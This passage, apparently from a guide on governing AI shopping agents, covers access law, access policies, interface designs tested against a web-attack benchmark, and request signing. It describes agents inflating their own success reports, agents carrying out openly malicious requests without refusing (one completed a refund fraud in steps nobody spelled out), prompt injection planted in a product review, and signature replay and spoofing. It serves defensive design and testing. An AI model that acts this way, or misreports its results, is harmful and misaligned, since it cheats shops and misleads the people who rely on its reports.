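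Limits on purpose are harder to enforce under the CFAA than limits on access. In *Van Buren*, a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, despite his improper purpose, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same logic, a shop that lets every token search its catalogue probably has no CFAA claim when an agent uses the search to collect prices for a competitor. The shop would have a contract claim if the provider had accepted terms that forbid this. Where possible, the shop should also make the token unable to do what the terms forbid, which would strengthen its case under the CFAA.

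The interface also makes such a contract much easier to obtain, because a shop can refuse to issue tokens until the agent provider registers and accepts its terms. The shop then has an agreement with Ana and another with the company that can change the agent's behavior.

The August reasoning fits some of the callers described earlier better than others. It suits Ben, the customer who sends an agent to read strangers' orders, because he accesses the records and does so on purpose. It is harder to apply to a hijacked agent. If text planted in a product review makes Ana's agent order a gift card for a stranger, Ana has accessed the shop in the court's sense, but neither she nor the provider intended the order. The person who wrote the review did, but may be impossible to find. Judge John Hinderaker asked at the hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent. The CFAA requires intentional access,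 so it may not cover an action that no identifiable person intended, and a service needs contracts and technical limits for those cases. Separate rules determine who pays for the gift card.

### The Doubao phone

The same argument took place in China in December 2025, over about a week and without a court. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a ZTE phone. The user could ask it to compare prices across shopping apps or send a message, and it would read the screen, open the apps and tap through them.

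It could do this because it was part of the phone's system software. Android lets such software generate touches inside other apps, a permission that ordinary apps can't obtain. The other apps received taps that looked like they came from the owner's finger, and none of their makers had agreed to take part.

Within days, WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, was signing out people who used the phone or refusing to let them log in. Tencent's side said that it had taken no special action and that the assistant had probably triggered existing security controls. ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Alipay and several banking apps also restricted the assistant. ByteDance replied that it acted only with the user's authorization and handed control back for payments, but on 5 December the company announced it would limit the assistant's use in financial apps, in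 some games, and in schemes that reward people for activity in an app.

Doubao's users had given the assistant permission to act for them, but this didn't stop it from being blocked. An app can enforce a refusal by itself if it can recognise the agent and the customer can't do without the app. Blocking the assistant also meant blocking its user, as with an agent in Ana's logged-in browser, so most of the harm fell on customers. A person in China who is locked out of WeChat for trying a new phone may lose touch with friends and be unable to pay for lunch.

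Chinese guidance on agents adopts dual authorization, under which an agent needs permission from both the user and the maker of the app it operates. The guidance describes voluntary good practice and gives app makers no new power to punish a company that ignores it, so in the Doubao dispute they relied on their own security controls for enforcement.

Dual authorization would have avoided the lockouts if ByteDance had sought permission first, but Tencent and Alibaba, whose affiliate runs Alipay, compete with ByteDance in AI and had little reason to agree. An assistant that works across every app on a phone would also need thousands of agreements. Services could publish standing permission for any agent that meets stated conditions, which would give both consents without a negotiation each time.

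### The competition argument against a veto

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue for limiting platforms' power to shut out agents. They distinguish agents that users control from agents controlled by the companies that already dominate search, communication and commerce. If those companies also control the agents, they expect surveillance to increase and leaving to become harder, because the software that chooses for people will belong to firms with an interest in the choice. They want public access to computing power and capable models, open standards that let agents work across services, and regulation to stop platforms from blocking competition. A platform that may refuse any agent can defeat the first two measures on its own.

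Amazon is a good test of this argument because it has agents of its own. Its assistant Rufus recommends products and manages baskets, and its Buy For Me tool lets people shop from other brands inside Amazon's app. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reported that Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to protect advertising, since agents "don’t have eyeballs" to see it. Amazon has also complained that Muse bypasses the personalised parts of its pages. This may deprive customers of suggestions based on their own history, and it certainly hurts a shop that earns money from what people see before they check out.

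The most persuasive of the services' three replies is about fraud. A shop that can't tell agents from human customers will find it harder to notice thieves, because the unusual speed and routes through the site that used to distinguish thieves are now also typical of legitimate agents. This justifies requiring agents to identify themselves, but not refusing the ones that do.

A shop may object that agents raise its server costs because they make many more requests than people and may buy no more. Limiting request volume or charging for heavy use is a much more targeted way to control those costs than refusing every agent.

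The reply about responsibility is that customers blame the shop when an agent buys the wrong thing. The Ninth Circuit doubted this in Amazon's case, but it had little evidence either way. A shop could test the claim by publishing the share of agent orders that end in a complaint or return, alongside the share for orders that customers place themselves. If the rates were similar, the reply would be much weaker.

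The case for overriding a refusal is strongest when the service is large and its users have nowhere else to go. If a small shop turns Ana's agent away, she can buy filters elsewhere and the shop loses a sale. A messaging network or a dominant marketplace can refuse agents without losing many customers, so its refusal is weaker evidence that agents are dangerous. Lawmakers in some countries have already required banks to give licensed outside firms access to a customer's account when the customer asks. A similar rule could require the largest platforms to accept users' agents unless the agents hide their identity or cause measurable harm. This would address most of Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar's concern and leave small services free to choose.

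### What a written access policy should state

If a bakery doesn't state what agents may do, everyone has to guess, including its staff. The policy can be short. Ana's shop might publish the following, with the figures adjusted to its traffic.

- **Permitted agents.** Any agent may use our agent interface once its provider has registered and accepted these terms. Agents may not use our customer pages, except as assistive technology for a disabled customer.
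- **Purposes.** An agent may search, compare, order and return goods for the customer who connected it. It may not collect prices, reviews or customer data for anyone else.
- **Volumes.** An agent may make up to 60 reads a minute and five orders a day for each customer. Providers can apply for more.
- **Disclosure.** Every request must name the agent and its provider. The provider must tell us which customer data it keeps and for how long.
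- **Grounds for refusal.** We may refuse an agent that hides its identity, exceeds these limits, continues after a customer disconnects it, or causes losses above a published rate. We will tell the provider which ground applies and answer appeals within ten working days.

The shop should put the same rules in its customer terms and its terms for agent providers. Otherwise, Ana and her agent's provider may agree to different rules, and the shop will enforce the stricter ones against whichever of them is less able to comply.

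Setting the volume limit per customer matters more than choosing the exact number. A single limit for each provider would restrict a popular agent with 100,000 honest users and leave plenty of room for a small agent built to scrape the catalogue. Neither limit stops misuse that needs only a few reads.

Disclosure works only if the company running the agent benefits from it. Perplexity left off its agent's label knowing that Amazon wanted to use the label to block the agent. The shop should therefore give agents that identify themselves better treatment than those that don't, such as higher limits. If its policy asks agents to declare themselves, it should never also list "being an agent" as a ground for refusal.

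When a shop refuses an agent, it should normally block the agent and leave the customer's account alone. Ana can't inspect her agent's traffic and may not know that it broke a rule. The shop can tell her which agent it blocked and why, and let her keep ordering by hand. If the shop runs its own assistant, it should state in its policy whether that assistant follows the same terms, because any competitor it has turned away will ask.

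## Choosing which operations and inputs to expose

The policy at Ana's shop allows agents to search for, compare, order and return goods. Its developers have to turn those four actions into operations a program can call, and decide which details of each call the agent may fill in.

### Three designs for one shop

The quickest design to build is endpoint-oriented, with one operation for each endpoint (an address where the shop's existing API accepts requests). To reorder the filters, Ana's agent would read the old order, create a new one and fill in its fields, much as the shop's website does. The agent can do almost anything a customer can do on the site. It can also set any parameter the API accepts, including some that the developers meant only for staff, such as an order's status.

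In a workflow-oriented design, each task has its own tool. The reorder tool might take only a past order and a quantity, and the shop's code works out the remaining fields. But the developers have to foresee the tasks. If Ana wants to split an order between two addresses and nobody has built a tool for that, her agent can't do it.

A query-oriented design gives the agent a single text box. The shop's own language model, called the planner, turns each sentence into an intent with typed slots, so the agent never picks an operation or fills in a field itself.

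Each design gives callers less control than the one before, so each should stop more attacks. Yang and Hu measured how many more each one stops and what honest users lose as a result.

### How Yang and Hu tested the designs

The Vela benchmark, described in an October 2026 preprint, contains 44 documented vulnerabilities from twelve families of web applications. These include the shop software PrestaShop, a set of WordPress plugins, and two training applications with deliberate flaws. Eighteen of the attacks need exact control of an input, for example to insert a database command into a search field. Fifteen use requests that look normal but break a rule about ownership, role or workflow, such as a customer's request for someone else's order. The other eleven involve files or other protected resources, through operations such as upload and import.

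The interface designers worked without seeing any vulnerability reports, because a designer who knew about the flaws could leave out the dangerous fields and make the interface look safer than it is. They collected the legitimate goals of each kind of user from documentation and normal traffic, then built all three designs around those goals. A trusted component supplied the user's identity in every call, so the agent couldn't claim to be someone else. The researchers added no defences aimed at the flaws and froze the interfaces before running any attack.

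They then carried out each attack in three ways against the same unpatched application, restoring its starting state before every attempt. First, they attacked through the application's native interface to confirm that the flaw was real. Next, they ran a script that attempted the same attack through the agent-facing interface. Finally, they gave the attack to an agent as a user's instructions and let it make its own calls. A failed script meant that the interface had blocked the attack, so they attributed a failure to the agent only when the script had succeeded.

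Agents sometimes claim successes that they haven't achieved, so Yang and Hu ignored the agents' reports and checked independently for the damage. For data theft, they looked for protected test data in a place the attacker could read. For tampering, they compared the stored data before and after. The agent had five attempts at each version of the request, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt caused the damage.

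### Attacks and legitimate workflows under each design

The table gives the results for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Before any attack, the researchers listed 50 legitimate workflows across the twelve families. They counted how many each design supported and how often the agent completed them.

| Design | Attacks that still worked (of 44) | Legitimate workflows supported (of 50) | Legitimate task attempts completed |
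|---|---|---|---|
| One operation per endpoint | 42 (95%) | 46 (92%) | 89% |
| One tool per workflow | 40 (91%) | 42 (84%) | 82% |
| Single query box | 17 (39%) | 23 (46%) | 41% |

Moving from endpoints to workflow tools stopped two more attacks, but four workflows no longer worked, so the benefit was small for the extra work. Most of the attacks use operations and fields that customers legitimately need. For example, Ben can look up a stranger's order with the same tool that Ana uses to look up her own. Fourteen of the fifteen attacks that break a business rule still worked through the workflow tools. The workflow tools stopped four attacks in total, all of which needed an operation or input that the tools didn't offer.

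The query box stopped 23 more attacks than the workflow tools, but it supported 19 fewer workflows. It was also less reliable on the workflows it did support, where the agent finished about 89% of attempts, compared with about 97% through either of the other designs. These percentages exclude unsupported workflows, which the completion figures count as failures.

These percentages measure only the effect of the interface, because every application still had its flaw. The 91% is the share of known flaws that a caller could still exploit through the workflow tools, so it is little help in judging the risk to a shop that has fixed its known flaws. It also doesn't estimate how exposed real services are, because the researchers chose the cases and built the interfaces themselves.

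### Removing functions or constraining inputs

Some of the query box's success comes from supporting fewer operations, just as a shop that published no operations would stop every attack. To isolate this effect, Yang and Hu looked at the 21 workflows that all three designs support, a set they fixed before seeing any attack results. Seventeen of the 44 attacks correspond to those workflows. The table's last column is the overall result minus the result for the shared workflows.

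| Design | Attacks that worked in the 21 shared workflows (of 17) | Attacks that worked elsewhere (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| One operation per endpoint | 16 | 26 |
| One tool per workflow | 15 | 25 |
| Single query box | 9 | 8 |

The query box still does better when all three designs support the same legitimate work, but the gap is smaller. In these shared workflows, 53% of attacks succeeded against the query box, compared with 88% against workflow tools.

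Eight attacks in this group failed against the query box. In six, the planner chose the right intent but lost the harmful value while filling the slots. In the other two, Claude Code failed to carry out an attack that the script had completed. So six of the 27 attacks that failed against the query box are direct evidence that constraining inputs can block an attack while preserving the workflow. The 19 failures outside the shared workflows are harder to interpret because they mix lost inputs with missing functions.

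Suppose the shop's ordering code has an old flaw that makes it run any database command sent in the quantity field. An endpoint operation that accepts the quantity as text will pass the command along. A typed slot that accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 10 can't hold the command, so the attack fails even though the flaw remains. Yang and Hu attribute the gap to these typed slots, not to the use of natural language. A workflow tool could have the same limits, and they consider tighter inputs the most promising refinement to test. They haven't tested it yet, so the design that looks best in theory has no measured results.

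Some inputs, such as a delivery note, can't be so narrow because they have to accept ordinary sentences. A planner that drops "leave it with the neighbour" has removed something the customer wanted. The shop can limit the note's length, but its backend must still treat the note as text to store, never as part of a command.

A service can also use a query box for only part of its interface. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) built four simulated shops and gave agents 91 shopping tasks. In their NLWeb design, agents search by sending a sentence but use separate tools for the basket and checkout. This design scored 0.76 on a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, compared with 0.75 for MCP tools and 0.67 for web pages. The models also processed about half as much text as with MCP tools. The models date from 2025, so today's agents would probably score higher on all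 three interfaces.

Steiner and colleagues ran no attacks, so their results show only that a query box doesn't have to reduce function as much as it did in Vela. Ana's shop could reasonably let agents search in free text, because a misunderstood search does little harm, and require typed tools for anything that spends money or changes a record.

### Changing the agent

Yang and Hu repeated the workflow-tool test with OpenAI's Codex and xAI's Grok Build. Codex succeeded in 40 attacks, the same number as Claude Code, and Grok Build succeeded in 38. The success rate therefore varied by at most 4.5 percentage points between agents, compared with almost 57 between interfaces.

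Grok Build failed to complete two attacks because it garbled or abandoned calls partway through multi-step workflows. It made similar mistakes on legitimate work and completed 76% of those attempts, compared with 82% for Claude Code and 83% for Codex. With double the budget, it completed one of the two attacks. The shop shouldn't rely on these mistakes for protection, since the next version of the agent may not make them.

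No attack failed because an agent refused, even though some requests stated the malicious goal openly. Agents may have refused some attempts, since an attack needed to work only once in five tries to count as a success. The agents ran with their makers' default instructions, and Yang and Hu had the test software approve every action automatically, reasoning that the attacker would be the one approving. Stricter instructions or approval by someone else might have stopped some attacks, but they tested neither. All three agents are sold mainly for programming. A shopping assistant might be more cautious, but Ben chooses his own agent and could pick a less cautious one.

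The agents also did not reliably make an attack harmless by rewording it. In four of the 40 attacks that succeeded against Claude Code, the agent changed an inessential detail, such as the name of an uploaded file, and the harmful part still worked.

### A refund for goods never returned

In one case, Claude Code made an incomplete attack work against crAPI, a training application published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. To return an item to its small shop, a customer clicks a button, receives a QR code and shows it at a postal counter, according to the challenge text that the blogger irboi746 quotes. The flaw is that the shop never verifies that the item came back before it issues the refund (OWASP LA slides, 2025).

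The attacker's request mentioned only the final step, submitting the return. Claude Code looked up the order, opened a return and then submitted it, and the shop credited the customer's balance. When the researchers replayed the submission without the two earlier calls, the balance didn't change. A script that made all three calls also got the refund, so the interface allowed everything the agent did. The agent saved the attacker from having to specify the steps.

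This happened in only one of the 40 successful attacks. Walkthroughs of crAPI's challenges are public, so the trick may have been in the model's training data, but the model probably didn't need to have seen it. An assistant that couldn't look up an order and open a return would be of little use to an honest customer who wants to return something.

The usual advice for flaws of this kind is to enforce the order of steps. MITRE's *CWE-841*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers applications that fail to do so. One of its examples is a file server that lists a user's files before anyone has logged in. OWASP's matching requirement, *Only business logic flows for the same user in sequential step order*, also tells developers not to let users skip steps.

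Enforcing the order of calls wouldn't have protected crAPI, because Claude Code made its three calls in the right order. The failed replay suggests that the application already enforced part of that order. But it never checked whether the parcel had arrived. The shop has to get that information from the warehouse because it can't trust the caller to report it accurately.

Ana's shop could record the state of each return and control every change from one state to the next.

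| Change of state | Who can trigger it | What the backend checks at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered to return open | The customer or her agent | The order is hers and is less than 30 days old |
| Return open to parcel received | The warehouse scanner | The label matches an open return |
| Parcel received to refunded | The shop's own payment code | The shop hasn't already refunded this item |

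An agent can then request a refund any number of times and in any order, but it has no operation that marks a parcel as received. The backend must read the current state on every call, because a return that was eligible a minute ago may have been refunded since.

An honest agent can also trigger a second refund if the connection drops before the shop's reply arrives and the agent sends the request again. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) notes that MCP doesn't itself ensure that a repeated request has no further effect. The shop should check whether the item has already been refunded and record the new refund in a single database transaction, so that two simultaneous requests can't both pass the check.

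### From a list of workflows to a checked call

The developers at Ana's shop should start by listing what customers legitimately do, using support tickets and records of which pages people visit. Doing this before they consider attacks, as Vela's designers did, lets them later measure how much legitimate use each restriction prevents. They then write one tool for each common workflow, leaving out account settings, which customers rarely need an agent to change.

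Designing read operations carefully can also limit what someone can learn by combining permitted reads. The company whose staff software let an agent guess at a colleague's medical treatment could replace the calendar operation with one that takes a list of people and returns a few times when they can all meet. An employee could still reconstruct much of a colleague's calendar through repeated requests, but this would take more calls and look less like planning a meeting.

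Next, the shop's server identifies the customer from the token, and none of the shop's tools has a field for a customer number. Twilio's *Rogue Agents* advises developers to treat a language model as an untrusted client, as they already treat browsers. In Twilio's product, software outside the model attaches the user's identity to each call, so planted text can't change that identity. Twilio is advertising the product, but a shop can follow the same principle without buying it.

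*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,137 MCP servers and found that 46.4% either required no authorization or reused an earlier approval without checking who was now calling. A server that reuses approvals might ask Ana to sign in, store her approval and then use it to serve the next caller. Tools for software developers dominate the sample, so the rate among shops could be quite different. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) tested 119 servers that do require sign-in, through OAuth, and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

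The shop then gives each input a type and limits. The right-hand column of the table lists what the backend still has to check because those limits can't establish it.

| Input | Type and limits | Check in the backend |
|---|---|---|
| Product number | An item in the catalogue | The shop can sell and deliver it to this customer |
| Quantity | A whole number from 1 to 10 | There is enough stock |
| Past order number | The shop's own format | The order belongs to this customer |
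| Checkout number | A random code that expires after an hour | This customer opened the checkout and hasn't yet paid |
| Delivery note | At most 200 characters | None, provided that the backend only stores and displays it as text |

The price isn't an input, since the shop can look it up. Twilio warns of a customer who discovers that a careless shop's agent will sell a truck for $1. The order's status isn't an input either. OWASP LA's slides describe another crAPI flaw, in which a customer adds the status "delivered" to a new order, or sets the quantity to zero, and gets the item without paying. The shop can block both attacks by rejecting any field it didn't list and requiring a quantity of at least one.

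The server has to enforce these limits on every call, because a hostile client can ignore the tool's published schema. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, requires servers to validate all tool inputs. The NSA adds that a server should check each input's type, range and size, and the context in which it will use the data.

Typed inputs don't stop Ben from entering a stranger's order number, because that number has the right format. According to ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10*, missing object-level authorization is the most common and damaging API vulnerability, and it arises because servers rely on identifiers that the client sends. The backend should check whether Ben is allowed to access the order, so that the same check covers the website and the mobile app. For a stranger's order, the shop should give the same "not found" answer as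 for an order that doesn't exist, so that Ben can't learn which order numbers are real.

Recent versions of MCP make this check more important. Since July 2026, the protocol has had no sessions, so a server can't use the connection to track whose basket is open. The specification recommends that the server issue an identifier, such as a basket number, which the model passes back with each later call. It calls this identifier "a name, not a capability", meaning that knowing a basket's number shouldn't be enough to open it. The server has to confirm on every call that the basket belongs to the caller.

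### Testing attacks and ordinary tasks together

Before launch, the shop should run its legitimate workflows and a set of attacks against the same version of the interface. The attacks should include a request for a stranger's order, a refund without a parcel, two simultaneous refunds and a database command in every text field. A script should try each attack first, and then at least one popular agent should try it. Whatever the agent reports, the testers should then check the database for damage, as Yang and Hu did.

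When an attack fails, the testers need to find out why. If the agent made a mistake in a call, a better agent may succeed later. If the interface lacked an operation the attack needed, a developer may later add it without knowing that its absence had blocked the attack. If the backend refused the call because the order belonged to someone else, the protection will still work against a better agent and after new operations are added. The shop should repeat the tests whenever it changes the interface or a popular agent gets a major update.

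Developers need to run the ordinary tasks as well as the attacks to see which legitimate uses each restriction blocks. Suppose the shop lowers the maximum quantity from ten to five. If the change stops no additional attacks and prevents three of twenty office customers from placing their usual order, the developers should restore the old limit.

The shop also needs tests that Vela doesn't provide. Yang and Hu excluded prompt injection, so their figures don't show how well each design limits the damage when planted text takes over an honest agent. The shop can test this by planting a product review like the gift-card one described earlier. If agents can buy gift cards through the interface, the order will pass every check in the table. The simplest remedy is to sell gift cards only on the website.

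## Checking which agent is calling and who runs it

Ana's shop admits agents whose providers have registered, so it needs to know which provider sent each request. Her access token helps because the shop issued it to one provider for use with one account, but anyone who copies the token can use it. The shop therefore wants separate evidence that the caller is the registered provider, and to know who is responsible for that provider's mistakes.

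### Names, addresses and shared keys

The user-agent string, which a program sends to identify itself, is the easiest evidence to collect and to fake. Any scraper can claim to be Chrome or Google's crawler (Srinivasan, 2026, *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement*). Legitimate agents sometimes have a reason to send a misleading name too. For example, an agent built on the Chromium browser may identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly (Meunier and Major, 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*).

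*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents. Six used Chrome-like names and home or local network addresses, which made them look like people browsing. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was AI.

A network address is harder to fake than a name, but it often belongs to someone other than the agent provider. Most providers rent servers from cloud companies, which reassign addresses between customers, so a list of trusted addresses soon goes out of date. A provider can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from a previous owner. If the agent runs on Ana's laptop, the shop sees only her home network's address.

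The shop could also give each provider a secret key to send with every request. This works for a few partners, but a provider that deals with 5,000 shops would need 5,000 secrets. If it reused one secret instead, any of those shops could impersonate it at the other 4,999, and if that secret leaked, the provider would have to replace it everywhere at once.

### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an agent provider sign its requests without sharing a secret with anyone. Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it on 1 September 2026. The adopted version, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, is still a draft and may change.

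The method uses two mathematically linked keys. The provider signs with the private key, which it keeps to itself. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one, so a dishonest shop learns nothing that would let it pose as the agent elsewhere.

1. The provider publishes its public key in a file at a fixed path on its own website. This file is the key directory.
2. When the agent calls the shop, the provider's software chooses which parts of the request to sign. It must include the shop's host name or the full web address, as well as the header that points to the key directory.
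3. The software adds the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the key and a label that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth. It signs all of this with the private key.
4. The request goes out with three extra headers, which contain the signature, the list of signed parts with their times, and the location of the key directory.
5. The shop fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and finds the key with the right fingerprint. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature and expiry time.
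6. If everything matches, the shop attributes the request to the directory's web address. It can log, limit or block that address as it would a network address.

Because the shop recognises the address and not the key, a provider can change keys without losing its reputation. It publishes the old and new keys together for a while, then removes the old one.

The shop has to record which directory each key came from. Suppose it stores all keys in one list without their sources. An attacker signs a request with his own key and names his own directory, so the shop adds his key to the list. He then signs another request with the same key but names Meta's directory. The shop finds the key in its list, accepts the signature and records the request as Meta's. Meta can't detect this because the shop never contacts Meta's directory.

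Fetching a directory is risky because the caller chooses the address. An attacker could supply the address of a machine inside the shop's network and make the shop's server contact it. The draft advises verifiers to block internal addresses and to limit the file's size and how long they wait for it.

A directory may also be offline when an honest agent calls. The draft therefore separates three results: verified, invalid, and unverified. A request is unverified when the shop couldn't get enough information to decide. Ana's shop might still answer an unverified catalogue search but hold an unverified order until the directory is back online. One provider's outage could affect all its customers at once, so the shop should expect many unverified requests to arrive together.

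### Replaying a captured signature

A signature protects only the parts of a request it covers. The September draft has a sample request for a page at origin.example.com. Its signature covers the host name and the pointer to the key directory, but nothing else about the request. The signature is valid for 11,111 seconds, or just over three hours.

Suppose Ana's agent sends her shop a signature like this at 10:00 while searching for filters. A contractor who can read the shop's server logs copies the three signature headers. Until 13:05, he can attach them to any request to the same shop. He can change the method from GET, which reads a page, to POST, which submits data. He can also replace the search path with the order path and write a body that orders ten packs. The signature still passes because the host name and the pointer haven't changed.

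An attacker who copies an agent's headers from logs would still need an access token to order from a shop on a customer's account, but the same logs may contain that customer's token. He could also use the headers with his own account to make a scraper look like a respected agent. Encryption between the agent and the shop stops an outsider on the network from copying the headers, so the likely sources are logs and the intermediary servers that handle requests after decryption.

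The provider can close these gaps by signing more of the request. In the table, each row adds one protection to those above it.

| Added protection | What a copied signature can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Turn a read into a submission | Read other pages |
| Path | Reach a different page or operation | Change the search terms or the body |
| Query parameters | Change the search terms | Change the body |
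| Digest of the body | Change the product or quantity | Repeat exactly the same request |
| Expiry after one minute | Work after that minute | Repeat the request within the minute |
| Single-use number, or nonce | Repeat the request at all | Nothing, if the shop rejects used numbers |

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from the body. The provider puts it in a header and signs that header, and the shop recomputes the digest from the body it receives. If the shop skips this step, an attacker can change the body without invalidating the signature. To protect the search terms, the provider can sign the full web address, which also covers the host and path. But that signature fails if an intermediary reorders the terms, so the draft describes signing individual parameters as more robust.

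The digest matters most for MCP because MCP calls are normally POST requests to one address, with the tool's name and inputs in the body. A search and an order can therefore have the same host, method and path. The draft makes the digest optional because most automated requests are GET requests, which rarely have a body. That is reasonable for a search engine's crawler but a poor default for a shop's MCP server.

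The draft requires providers to add only one of the protections in the table, an expiry time, so the shop has to set its own minimum. If an order arrives with too little signed, the shop can refuse it and reply with a list of the parts it wants signed.

The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for reused nonces. For sites that do check, shorter lifetimes also mean fewer nonces to store. A shop that receives 100 signed requests a second has to remember 6,000 nonces if signatures last a minute, and about 1.1 million if they last as long as the draft's sample signature. The shop must check and record each nonce in one step, or two copies of a request that arrive at the same time could both pass.

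None of these protections helps if someone steals the private key. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key, so the provider has to remove it from the directory and wait for shops to fetch the directory again. The draft's sample directory lets shops keep a copy for a day, during which the stolen key still works. Short signature lifetimes, which the draft describes as the only faster remedy, limit the use of copied signatures but don't stop a thief who has the key from making new ones. The provider could warn a shop faster by phone, if the shop has given it a number.

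### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a certain address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorized. They designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them, so they accept that an agent can abandon one address and start again with another.

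A fraudster could register a web domain that sounds like a famous shopping agent, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. If a shop blocks that domain, the fraudster can buy another for about $10. The signature does prevent the fraudster from using the famous agent's own domain.

Signatures therefore stop impostor agents, but they don't stop Ben or a planted product review, since the agent is genuine in both cases. Cloudflare concedes that knowing whether a client is human or a bot doesn't solve a website's problems, since a site may welcome some bots and want to keep out some humans.

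Sometimes the signature doesn't identify the company that built the agent, because many agents work through a browser that another company hosts in the cloud. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines a "signed agent" as one that end users direct, that complies with Cloudflare's policy, and whose infrastructure or browser platform signs the requests. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore signs its browser traffic with one key for the whole service, according to Rijo, though Amazon plans separate keys for each customer. Until then, a shop that blocks the key because of one bad agent also blocks every other agent on the platform.

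Signing is still uncommon. Of the 30 agents in the 2025 index, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Google has since begun signing some requests, but Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google still recommends network addresses, address lookups and user-agent strings as the main checks. According to the bot-detection firm DataDome, cited in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026), Meta started signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October 2026 without announcing it. Few of Muse's requests were signed by the end of the month.

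The shop therefore can't treat a missing signature as evidence of abuse on its web pages, and has to judge unsigned visitors there by their behavior. It can, however, make signing a condition of registration for its agent-facing interface.

The working group's charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, limits the work to sites that mainly serve people and excludes APIs, agent-to-agent interfaces and the authentication of users. The method works on any web request, so the shop can still use it for MCP but can't expect the group to address problems specific to MCP. The charter also set April 2026 as the date for submitting finished specifications, but the group adopted its first draft about five months later, when companies were already using the protocol.

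API Evangelist's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* describes another IETF draft, which does cover API calls. It proposes treating an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running piece of software. Each agent has one identifier and gets short-lived credentials only after supplying evidence about its software and where it is running. The proposal combines existing standards and lets agents sign requests in the same underlying format as Web Bot Auth. It suits a company that runs both the agent and the service and can inspect its own software, but Ana's shop would have to trust evidence from a provider whose machines it can't inspect.

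### Agent cards and registries

The shop can look up who claims to run an agent. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose that each provider publish an agent card, a small file with the agent's name, a contact address and the location of its keys. The card can also include the reason the agent collects data, the expected number of requests, and whether a user's request or a schedule triggers its visits.

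The provider writes the information on the card. A signature can show that the key holder published it, but not that it is true. For example, an agent whose card states a limit of ten requests a second may send a thousand. The shop can still compare the agent's behavior with what the card states, and use the contact listed there if the two differ.

A registry in this proposal is a list of links to agent cards. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious operators may include properties that don't belong to them. A registry is therefore only as reliable as the checks its owner makes before adding an entry, and the proposal doesn't specify any. According to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, Visa and Mastercard use Web Bot Auth with their own lists, and shopping agents register with a payment network.

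Cards are still useful for connecting two separate checks, because the same file can identify the provider when Ana signs in through OAuth and when the agent signs its requests. The shop can record the card's address when it issues her token, then reject any call whose signature points to a different address. A thief who has stolen only the token can't use it, because he can't produce the right signature.

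### Connecting an agent to someone accountable

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides this problem into three parts. Identity binding establishes a person's or company's legal identity and links it to an agent or its actions. Certification checks claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID holds this information for one instance of the agent, which is a copy that works for a particular user and has its own history and memory.

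The distinction between an agent and an instance matters because Ana and Ben use the same product, and a shop that knows only the product's name has to admit both of them or neither. Cloudflare makes the same point with Ezra, an imaginary assistant who runs errands for four clients. When one client uses her to guess passwords at a bank, the bank has no option but to ban her, which also shuts out the other three (Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*).

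Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that Cloudflare introduced a Hashed User ID in November 2026, a code that lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent. Ana's shop doesn't need it on its agent interface, where each token already belongs to a customer. The code would help on the shop's public pages, where hundreds of people may arrive through one hosted browser without signing in.

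Chan and colleagues compare identity binding to a car's licence plate. Other drivers can't read the owner's name from the plate, but the authorities can look it up after a crash. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the identity of an agent's user and reveal it only when needed, such as in a legal case. They note that internet providers already do something similar when they share customer information in criminal investigations. But the intermediary would become an attractive target for hackers, because its records would connect people with everything their agents had done.

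In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper proposing a project to show how organisations could use existing standards, including OAuth, to identify software agents and control what they access. NIST asked for comments on the paper, which set no requirements. Its main examples are agents that work inside an organisation, where the employer already knows who installed the software. NIST also started an initiative on agent standards that month, with agent security and identity among its research topics. Neither the paper nor the initiative gave shops a test for deciding whether to trust an agent run by someone they don't know.

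### What bank licences add

Banks already let outside software act for their customers. Budgeting apps used to ask people for their bank passwords, then log in and copy the account pages, much as a browser agent might do today. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) replaced this with access for licensed providers.

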